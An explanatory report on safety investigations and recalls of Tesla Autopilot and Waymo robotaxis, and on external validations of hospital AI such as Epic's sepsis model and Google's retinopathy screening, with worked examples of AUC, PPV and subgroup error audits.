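Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must supervise it at all times. The NTSB investigated three crashes in which Autopilot was engaged and the driver died.

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across a divided highway in front of a Tesla Model S. The car hit the side of the trailer at 74 mph. Neither Autopilot nor the driver braked. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and to the car driver's inattention, caused by overreliance on automation. It named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because the design let the driver disengage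 for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against.

NHTSA had examined the same crash and closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. The car's emergency braking was not designed for traffic crossing its path, so in the agency's view it had performed as intended. The two investigations differed roughly as verification differs from validation, since NHTSA largely asked whether the system had worked as its designers intended, while the NTSB asked whether the design was adequate for the way people used it.

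In March 2018, Autopilot steered a Model X out of its lane on a freeway in Mountain View, California, into the paved triangle between the main road and an exit ramp, then accelerated towards the cruising speed the driver had set. The car hit a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. An earlier crash had crushed the cushion in front of the barrier, and the state had not yet replaced it. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before impact, and the board concluded that a game on the driver's phone had probably distracted him. This time the board named Autopilot's steering first in the probable cause, along with the driver's lack of response, and listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers as a contributing factor.

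The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 was very similar to the one in Williston. A truck pulled across a highway, and a Model 3 drove under the trailer at 69 mph. The car's driver had switched on Autopilot about 10 seconds earlier. The board again cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's overreliance on automation. It also faulted Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA for having no way to check that manufacturers had built in such limits.

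### The common weakness

After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict their systems to suitable conditions and to better detect whether drivers were paying attention. By early 2020, all but Tesla had replied.

Tesla's manual described the steering function as meant for highways with ramps and no cross traffic. The software did not enforce this, and both Florida roads had cross traffic. Tesla told the NTSB that an operational design domain did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where the system is suitable. That is defensible as a matter of definition, since engineers devised the term for systems that drive by themselves. But it makes drivers responsible for judging which situations the software can handle, and they have few clues to go on, because Autopilot follows a lane just as smoothly on a road with crossings as on one without.

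The attention check was weak in all three cars. It measured the turning force on the steering wheel. If the car detected none for some time, it showed a warning, then sounded a chime, and eventually slowed down. A driver could pass the check with the weight of one hand on the wheel while looking at a phone, and could let go altogether between warnings. Tesla later began using a camera inside the car as well.

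The Mountain View crash only partly fits the pattern, because it happened on a freeway, the kind of road Tesla intended Autopilot for. Restricting Autopilot to freeways might have prevented the two Florida crashes but would not have prevented this one. A better attention check could have helped in all three, though in Delray Beach it would have had only about 10 seconds to work.

### The 2023 recall

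NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after 11 crashes in which Teslas using driver assistance hit vehicles at emergency scenes. It upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022 and published its results when it closed the case in April 2024.

The office had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set 489 aside, for example because it lacked data or because another driver had caused the crash. It sorted the remaining 467 as follows:

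| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to | 211 |
| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver unintentionally switched off the steering | 111 |

The frontal crashes were the most severe, with 14 deaths. The office had enough data on 109 of these crashes to estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. The investigators concluded that drivers expected more of Autopilot than it could do and that Tesla's weak attention check did not suit a system that would run almost anywhere. They called Tesla an outlier among makers of similar systems.

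The count probably misses many crashes, because Tesla's cars generally sent crash data automatically only when an airbag or similar device had deployed, and NHTSA estimated that airbags deploy in about 18% of police-reported crashes. On the other hand, the number of crashes among heavy users of a popular product does not by itself show whether those people would have crashed less without it.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. According to the recall report, the defect was that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing it. Tesla issued a software update that made the warnings more prominent and added checks for drivers who used the steering function off the highway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings would lose access to that function. After the update, drivers could still use Autopilot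 on roads it was not designed for.

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and said it was carrying out the recall to resolve the investigation. It has maintained that the driver is responsible at all times, that the car's warnings make this clear, and that people who use Autopilot crash less often per mile than people who do not. The first two points are true but incomplete. The crash figures are hard to interpret because drivers use Autopilot mostly on highways, where everyone crashes less often per mile. A driver who plays a game at 70 mph is certainly at fault, but by 2023 Tesla had seen this kind of misuse for seven years, and NHTSA argued that a manufacturer has to design for misuse it can foresee.

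On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a recall query into whether the remedy worked. It cited crashes in cars that had the update and its own preliminary tests of updated cars. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. In a May 2024 letter to Tesla, the agency said there had been 20 crashes after the update.

### Full Self-Driving and the open cases

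Tesla also sells Full Self-Driving, a more ambitious system that handles city streets, turns and traffic lights. Despite the name, the version sold to private owners is driver assistance too. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million cars with it, according to a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that 天天值得买 (2026) reposted as *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车*. The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes and 23 injured people. In six of them, a car had entered a junction on red and collided with another vehicle. NHTSA had already been investigating four crashes in poor visibility since October 2024.

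Reports of fatal crashes have continued. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, described one in which a Tesla crossed onto the other side of a divided road and killed a man there. A month later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more cases in federal filings. These reports are hard to use because parts of the public records are redacted and "engaged" is a loose term. Federal rules require a report if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the driver may have taken over before the impact, and the software may have had nothing to do with the crash.

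On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin, Texas. These cars have no driver, so for them Tesla can no longer argue that the driver chooses where the system is suitable. The day service began, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla's declaration that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The agency is seeking the process and data behind the declaration, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards do not apply to the car.

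### How an update made robotaxis pass school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has run driverless robotaxis for years. Its school-bus recall is an unusually clear example of a regression, a fault introduced by changing software that previously worked correctly.

In every US state, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars would stop for such a bus and then sometimes drive on while the signals were still active. Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

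1. The software had long included features to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, a category that covered public buses and school buses.
2. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September.
3. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the way of that bus or of another priority vehicle.
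4. The older features then applied, and the car moved off so as not to block the other vehicle.

Waymo did not explain why the new method produced that result. The method may have more readily predicted that a stopped bus was about to move, but that is a guess. The two rules conflicted because one required the car to stay behind a bus with its stop arm out, and the other required it to get out of a bus's way. Nothing guaranteed that the first rule would take precedence, but this had no effect as long as the predictions kept the second rule from applying.

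Testing each part against its own specification could have missed this fault. The new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average, and the older features did what Waymo had built them to do. Engineers guard against such interactions with regression tests, which rerun old scenarios after every change. To catch this fault, the tests would have needed to simulate a stationary school bus with its signals on, for long enough and in enough detail for the new method to misjudge it.

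On September 22, a Waymo robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past its extended stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of the fault. Its engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. The company began distributing a fix on November 5, and every affected car had it by November 17. The new software no longer prioritized avoiding an obstruction over waiting for a school bus. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on December 2, and the filing, dated December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all from September 25 to November 14, and of no collisions.

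### Did the fix work?

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported the update complete (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). NHTSA will examine whether the update was an adequate remedy and what caused the later incidents, but has not concluded that the remedy failed.

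Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is not public, but local counts give some idea of the scale. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

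That "most" of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence than it sounds. The faulty release was in broad use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and the query opened almost 51 weeks later. If the incidents NHTSA counted span that whole time, a majority could fall after the fix even if the weekly number had dropped by four fifths. Waymo's own reply makes a drop that large less likely. If there were no incidents after March, the later ones must all have happened within about 19 weeks, and a majority then implies that the weekly number fell by roughly half at most. Both calculations ignore school holidays and fleet growth, and the second wrongly treats citations as equivalent to incidents.

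Either way, some cars kept passing school buses after the update. The cause may have been the same mechanism or another problem that the first fault had hidden. If NHTSA finds another cause, the recall could be too narrow even if Waymo described the regression correctly.

### Flooded roads

The next recall concerned cars driving into floodwater. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove in. RTTNews' *Waymo Recalls 3,800 Robotaxis Due To Flood Risk* reported incidents in Austin and San Antonio, including one in which floodwater carried an empty robotaxi into a creek.

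The sensors worked in this case, and the fault was in how the software responded to the warning. On faster roads, the software could slow the vehicle for a possible flood when it should have stopped it. That fits the standard's category of insufficient specification, though Waymo did not use the term.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It had no finished software remedy when it filed, so it narrowed the operational design domain to keep cars away from places and weather with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This restriction takes effect quickly and works even if the software can't recognise floodwater, but people and forecasts must identify the risky places in time. A sudden storm could still catch a car already on the road.

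### Freeways and hand signals

CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* notes that Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025. The following spring, its cars began driving into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone.

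Waymo gave two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. In the second case, as in the school-bus fault, a sensible rule overrode a more important one. The company stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, and had updated all its driverless cars by June 29. The new software recognised construction zones better, ranked them higher among hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help cars that still entered one. Freeway rides began to resume on June 25.

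Citing later recall documents, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that there were eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. A DMV spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, even after the corrective measures that followed the May incidents. The order remains in force until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem. After the order, Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide.

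Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The first covers driving in closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on a remedy and reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents. It treated the problem as a new defect, while the DMV described it as a recurrence of the old one. The incident counts show no clear improvement, with 13 in 38 days in the June filing and 11 in 40 days in the later documents. However, nobody has published the freeway miles for either period, and Waymo restricted freeway driving during the first.

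The other November recall concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers' account of cars that did not stay stopped suggests that the car moved because it could no longer detect the signal. If so, the fault resembles the one in Tempe and San Francisco, where software lost information about a person who was still there. Waymo completed the update on November 6, before it filed the recall.

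News reports differ on how many cars the November recalls cover. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives 3,871, the same number as in the June filing and probably copied from it. Rivers gives 4,488, apparently for each recall. The higher figure is more plausible, since it would cover Waymo's whole driverless fleet after several months of growth.

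| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | State of the remedy at filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on past stopped school buses | Complete |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Entering flooded roads | Interim restrictions |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | Software update under way |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | In development, freeway trips suspended |
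| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responding wrongly to manual traffic control | Complete |

Federal agencies are also investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo responds that its cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do, and it has better evidence for this than most companies in the field can offer. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared Waymo's driverless crashes up to January 2025 with human crash rates in the same cities. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. Crashes with a suspected serious injury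 were 85% lower, although that estimate is based on a handful of events. By September 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers.

Waymo employees made the comparison, and it required judgement. People don't report every minor crash to the police, whereas Waymo must report nearly all of its own, so the researchers adjusted the human figures upwards for some outcomes. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober, attentive driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Still, the differences are so large that these choices are unlikely to explain all of them, and robotaxis do replace average drivers to some extent.

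More importantly, the study covered city streets but not freeways, so it provides no evidence about the roads where California has barred the cars. It also ended seven months before the software release that caused the school-bus fault, and a crash rate pooled over many versions mostly reflects the older ones.

### A low average and a repeated failure

A low crash rate is compatible with regular failure in one kind of scene for the reason given earlier about average error in training, with an extra step. Suppose a fleet meets a certain scene *n* times per million miles, breaks the rule there with probability *v*, and injures someone in a fraction *h* of those violations. That scene then adds

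*n* × *v* × *h*

injury crashes per million miles. To take invented numbers, let a fleet meet 100 stopped school buses per million miles and wrongly pass one in ten of them, and let one such pass in 10,000 injure a child. The scene contributes 100 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.001 injury crashes per million miles. If the fleet's overall rate is 0.6 and the human rate is 3, the fault raises the fleet's rate to 0.601, and its advantage over human drivers is still 80%. Over 100 million miles the cars would illegally pass 1,000 school buses, and most likely no child would be hurt.

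Defenders of Waymo can reasonably conclude from this that, if the aim is to reduce injuries, a thousand harmless violations matter less than the hundreds of injuries avoided elsewhere, and that a restriction that sends passengers back to human drivers could do net harm. A national association of school-transport officials has estimated that people illegally pass stopped school buses tens of millions of times a year. Waymo's Safety Board looked at human rates of this kind before deciding on the recall, but the filing does not include the comparison, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cars handled stopped school buses better or worse than people do.

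One weak point in the argument is *h*, which nobody has measured for a robotaxi passing a school bus. Waymo said that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing, which should keep *h* low. But we would expect a dozen citations without a collision whether *h* were one in 10,000 or one in 100. The risk also falls on particular people, such as children getting off a bus or crews repairing a freeway at night, who gain little from safer intersections across town. This uneven risk is a form of bias, though neither NHTSA nor the DMV has described it that way.

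Regulators who act on violations before anyone is hurt are using information that the crash rate doesn't contain. To judge whether a repair has worked, they would need the number of violations per school bus or per closed lane encountered. Waymo could probably calculate these rates from its logs, but its recall filings do not include them.

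## Tests of hospital AI on new patients

Hospitals can usually work out how often a model was right, because their records cover every patient it scored. Waymo's recall filings leave out the equivalent figure, how often its cars handled a scene correctly. In an external validation, researchers take patients whose data was not used to build the model, use a fixed definition to decide which of them had the disease, and compare the results with the model's scores. They can use old records or follow new patients as they arrive. In a silent trial, the model scores new patients but staff never see the scores, so the scores cannot influence who gets tested or treated.

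### Sensitivity, positive predictive value and AUC

Suppose a model gives eight patients a risk score. Three have the disease and score 9, 8 and 3. The other five score 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2. If the hospital sets the alert threshold at 6, the model flags the four patients who score 6 or higher, two of whom are ill. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it flags, here 2/3, or 67%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 2/4, or 50%. Lowering the threshold to 3 would raise sensitivity to 100% and cut PPV to 3/7, or 43%.

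The area under the ROC curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, which would be 0.5 if the scores were random. The example has three ill patients and five healthy ones, which makes 15 pairs. The ill patients who scored 9 and 8 each outrank all five healthy patients, and the one who scored 3 outranks only one, so the AUC is 11/15, or 0.73.

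An AUC of 0.73 does not mean that the model is right about 73% of patients, and it says little about how many alerts will be false. That depends heavily on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

The false-alarm rate is the share of healthy patients the AI flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who are ill. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the PPV is 77% if 30% of patients are ill, but only 14% if 2% are ill.

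### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose software holds the electronic records of more than half of American hospitals, released a model that regularly gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted items from the patient's record. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

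Hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis tool without authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* (2024) describes the first AI sepsis tool that the FDA authorized. A later section covers whether the law required clearance.

In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* covering 27,697 adults and 38,455 stays at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code along with two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours. The table below shows the results with the alert set at a score of 6. Some cells are calculated by subtraction from the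 published totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while flagging 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Its AUC was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

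### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the Michigan set-up hypothetical and said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients. According to Epic, doctors and nurses on the wards would use a higher threshold and get fewer false alarms.

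That is a fair description of the trade-off, but it doesn't explain the model's poor results. A threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range. The model missed two thirds of the cases at that threshold and would have missed more at a higher one. The AUC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

Epic had a better argument about the 183 sepsis patients the model flagged who had not received timely antibiotics. The researchers described them as only 7% of sepsis cases, and Epic replied that the hospital might otherwise have missed them. Both descriptions are correct. For one hospital in under a year, 183 patients is a lot, if the alerts would have led to earlier treatment. But staff would have had to assess 6,971 flagged stays to find them, about 38 for each patient, and most of the model's correct alerts were for patients already getting timely antibiotics.

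The two sides also disagreed about what sepsis is and when it starts. To develop the model, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh told the University of Michigan that billing practices vary between hospitals, and that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. No single test establishes sepsis, and the Michigan definition also relied partly on diagnosis codes. But the choice of onset matters more than the choice of codes, because a warning is of little use if the doctor is already ordering treatment when it arrives.

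### Learning from the doctor's suspicion

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this timing matters. They calculated the model's accuracy for 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They did this three times, each time counting only scores from before a certain point.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
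|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the formal criteria.

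Epic's model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so a doctor who prescribed them could raise the patient's score. Researchers call this label leakage because the inputs contain information about the answer. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, told the University of Michigan that the data might encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". A model that depends on signs of suspicion may also be less accurate at a new hospital, because staff there order tests for different reasons. If a hospital measured lactate in everyone, for example, an order for the test would not indicate that a doctor suspected sepsis.

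The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 probably overstates the effect of leakage. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51, which is more than half the drop in Epic's model. One reason is that less information is available early in a stay. Another may be that the method takes each patient's highest score in the period, and patients whose doctors act quickly have less time to reach a high one. Only the extra drop in Epic's model points to leakage. Whatever the cause, Epic's model was no better than chance in the period when a warning would have been most useful.

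### Learning the hospital

A model can also learn to recognise where a patient was treated. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from some American hospital systems and tested them on X-rays from another. The networks often did worse at the new site. They could also identify an X-ray's hospital system almost without error, and pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from one system than in those from the others.

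A calculation with invented numbers shows how recognizing the hospital can raise a model's score. Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and 300 show pneumonia at the first but only 10 at the second. A model ignores the lungs and gives every X-ray from the first hospital one score and every X-ray from the second a lower one. Of all pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, 97% × 59% = 57% have the ill patient from the first hospital and the healthy patient from the second, and the model ranks these correctly. Another 42% of pairs come from the same hospital and are ties, which count as half. The AUC, the share of pairs ranked correctly, is therefore about 0.57 + 0.21 = 0.78. At a third hospital, where every X-ray would get the same score, it would be 0.5.

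Testing the model on new patients from the first two hospitals would not reveal the problem, because the shortcut works just as well on them. The animal classifier that relied on snow in the background had the same weakness. Adding more hospitals to the training data may not help either if the disease is much more common at some than at others. When Zech and colleagues created such a difference on purpose, the networks scored better on the combined data from the training hospitals but not on data from the outside hospital.

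### The second version

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of Epic's first sepsis model, covering 922,754 cases, and reported a combined AUC of 0.65. The measure of disagreement between sites was 99.7%, meaning that chance could explain almost none of the variation in their results. The combined AUC is therefore a poor guide to how the model would perform at a particular hospital.

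Epic released a second version in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before use, and it adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. Both changes responded to the criticisms above.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, each of which had first tuned it on its own records. The researchers ran the old version in the background for comparison. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, with a range of 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis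 cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score needed for an alert | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The site with the highest AUC did not have the most reliable alerts. The software ranked patients better at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but sepsis was so much rarer at MetroHealth that a larger share of alerts there were false. The thresholds also varied widely between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and the software would not have warned it.

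Leakage seems to be a much smaller problem in the new version. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell by about 0.01 to 0.03. Among the cases the model caught, its typical lead over clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan.

However, some of the model's apparent accuracy comes from patients who are easy to classify. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a silent trial of the second version on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. The overall AUC was 0.89, but 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, for whom the decision is harder, the AUC was 0.75.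 It is therefore risky to compare the new figures with the 0.63 from 2021, because that figure came from admitted patients. The comparison of both versions on the same visits is much better evidence that the model improved.

Dutta and colleagues also tested the model against three common definitions of sepsis. At a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11.4% of alerts were correct under the definition Epic had used to train it, compared with 6.8% under the one Medicare uses for quality reporting and 5.9% under the CDC's. They write that accuracy did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their results include one exception, a drop from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Another measure of accuracy rose in that comparison, so the drop may partly reflect a change in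 the patients included.

Both studies used the definition of sepsis that Epic trained the model on. It counts only patients who eventually got cultures and antibiotics, so results based on it leave out anyone whose sepsis the staff never noticed. The study of four health systems also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving, before the hospital had the blood count that the model needs for a reliable early score. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis patients. If the model catches 60% of the rest, it warns in advance of about 42% of all cases.

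Staff at the four health systems would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts, but that does not make the remaining ones more accurate. According to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model as of August 2025, slightly more than the 95 that had moved to the new one.

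### An accurate model in Thai clinics

An accurate model can still fail if the clinic cannot supply the inputs it needs. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 1,500 ophthalmologists, half of whom practise in Bangkok, according to *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*. Nurses in local clinics photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that a result could take up to ten weeks. Google's model could produce one in ten minutes, with about 90% accuracy in the laboratory.

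Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the system in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed them. The main difficulty was that clinics with few resources often could not take photographs of the quality the model required, so it left many ungraded. Slow internet connections added delays.

Rejecting a blurred photograph is sensible, because a guess could send a patient home with untreated disease. But an accuracy test that includes only gradable photographs does not measure how often the model will reject them in practice. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model catches 95% of disease in the photographs it accepts but rejects one in five. It then identifies only 0.95 × 0.8 = 76% of ill patients at the clinic. Patients whose photographs are rejected still have to wait for a specialist, which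 the model was meant to prevent.

Google continued the project and later announced partnerships with companies in India and Thailand that aim to provide 6 million free screenings over ten years, about a million of them in Thailand. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) checked the algorithm's results after deployment at Aravind Eye Hospital, using a sample of about 1% of photographs. They noted that little data had been published on how such algorithms perform in clinical use, although the Thai study had shown the need for it five years earlier.

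### Inaccuracy and harm

These studies measured errors and obstacles, and none showed that a model had injured a patient. Epic's model missed 1,709 sepsis cases in Michigan, but not all of those patients went untreated. The validation studies did not measure how often a missing alert falsely reassured staff, or whether false alarms led to needless antibiotics or led staff to ignore real alarms.

The evidence of benefit is also weak. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner when a hospital used the first version. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the model improved outcomes, a before-and-after comparison in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44%. They distrust it, partly because alerts may lead staff to diagnose milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone. For example, if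 20 of 100 severely ill patients die, the death rate is 20%, but including another 50 mild cases with one death lowers it to 14%.

A randomised trial could separate these effects, but it would have to be large. About one in ten of the sepsis patients at the four health systems died in hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 10% to 9% at the usual significance level, a trial would need roughly 13,500 sepsis patients with alerts and as many without. The four systems together had only 7,401 sepsis patients. A model could therefore cause or prevent many deaths without any single hospital being able to tell.

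## Audits for unequal error between groups of people

A single accuracy figure for all of a hospital's patients, or all the pedestrians in a city, can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose testers give an AI system 1,000 cases that it should detect. Group A supplies 950, and the system detects 912 of them, or 96%. Group B supplies the other 50, and the system detects 38, or 76%. The overall detection rate is 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, even though the system misses people in group B six times as often as people in group A.

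Testing 50 people also gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate for group B. With 38 of 50 detected, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 63% to 86%, so the gap between the groups is probably real but could be anywhere from 10 to 33 points. If the system had detected 46 of the 50, the interval would run from about 81% to 97%, and the testers couldn't tell whether it missed people in both groups equally often or missed people in group B almost five times as often. To measure a rate near 76% to within five points, they would need about 280 cases from group B, or 5,600 cases in total if that group still made up 5% of the test.

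Audits often have too few cases in some subgroups to measure differences in error precisely. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026) reports no notable differences between AI and human readers across subgroups such as age and ethnicity, but 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. Among women of unspecified ethnicity, sensitivity was 6 points lower with the AI, with an interval from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher.

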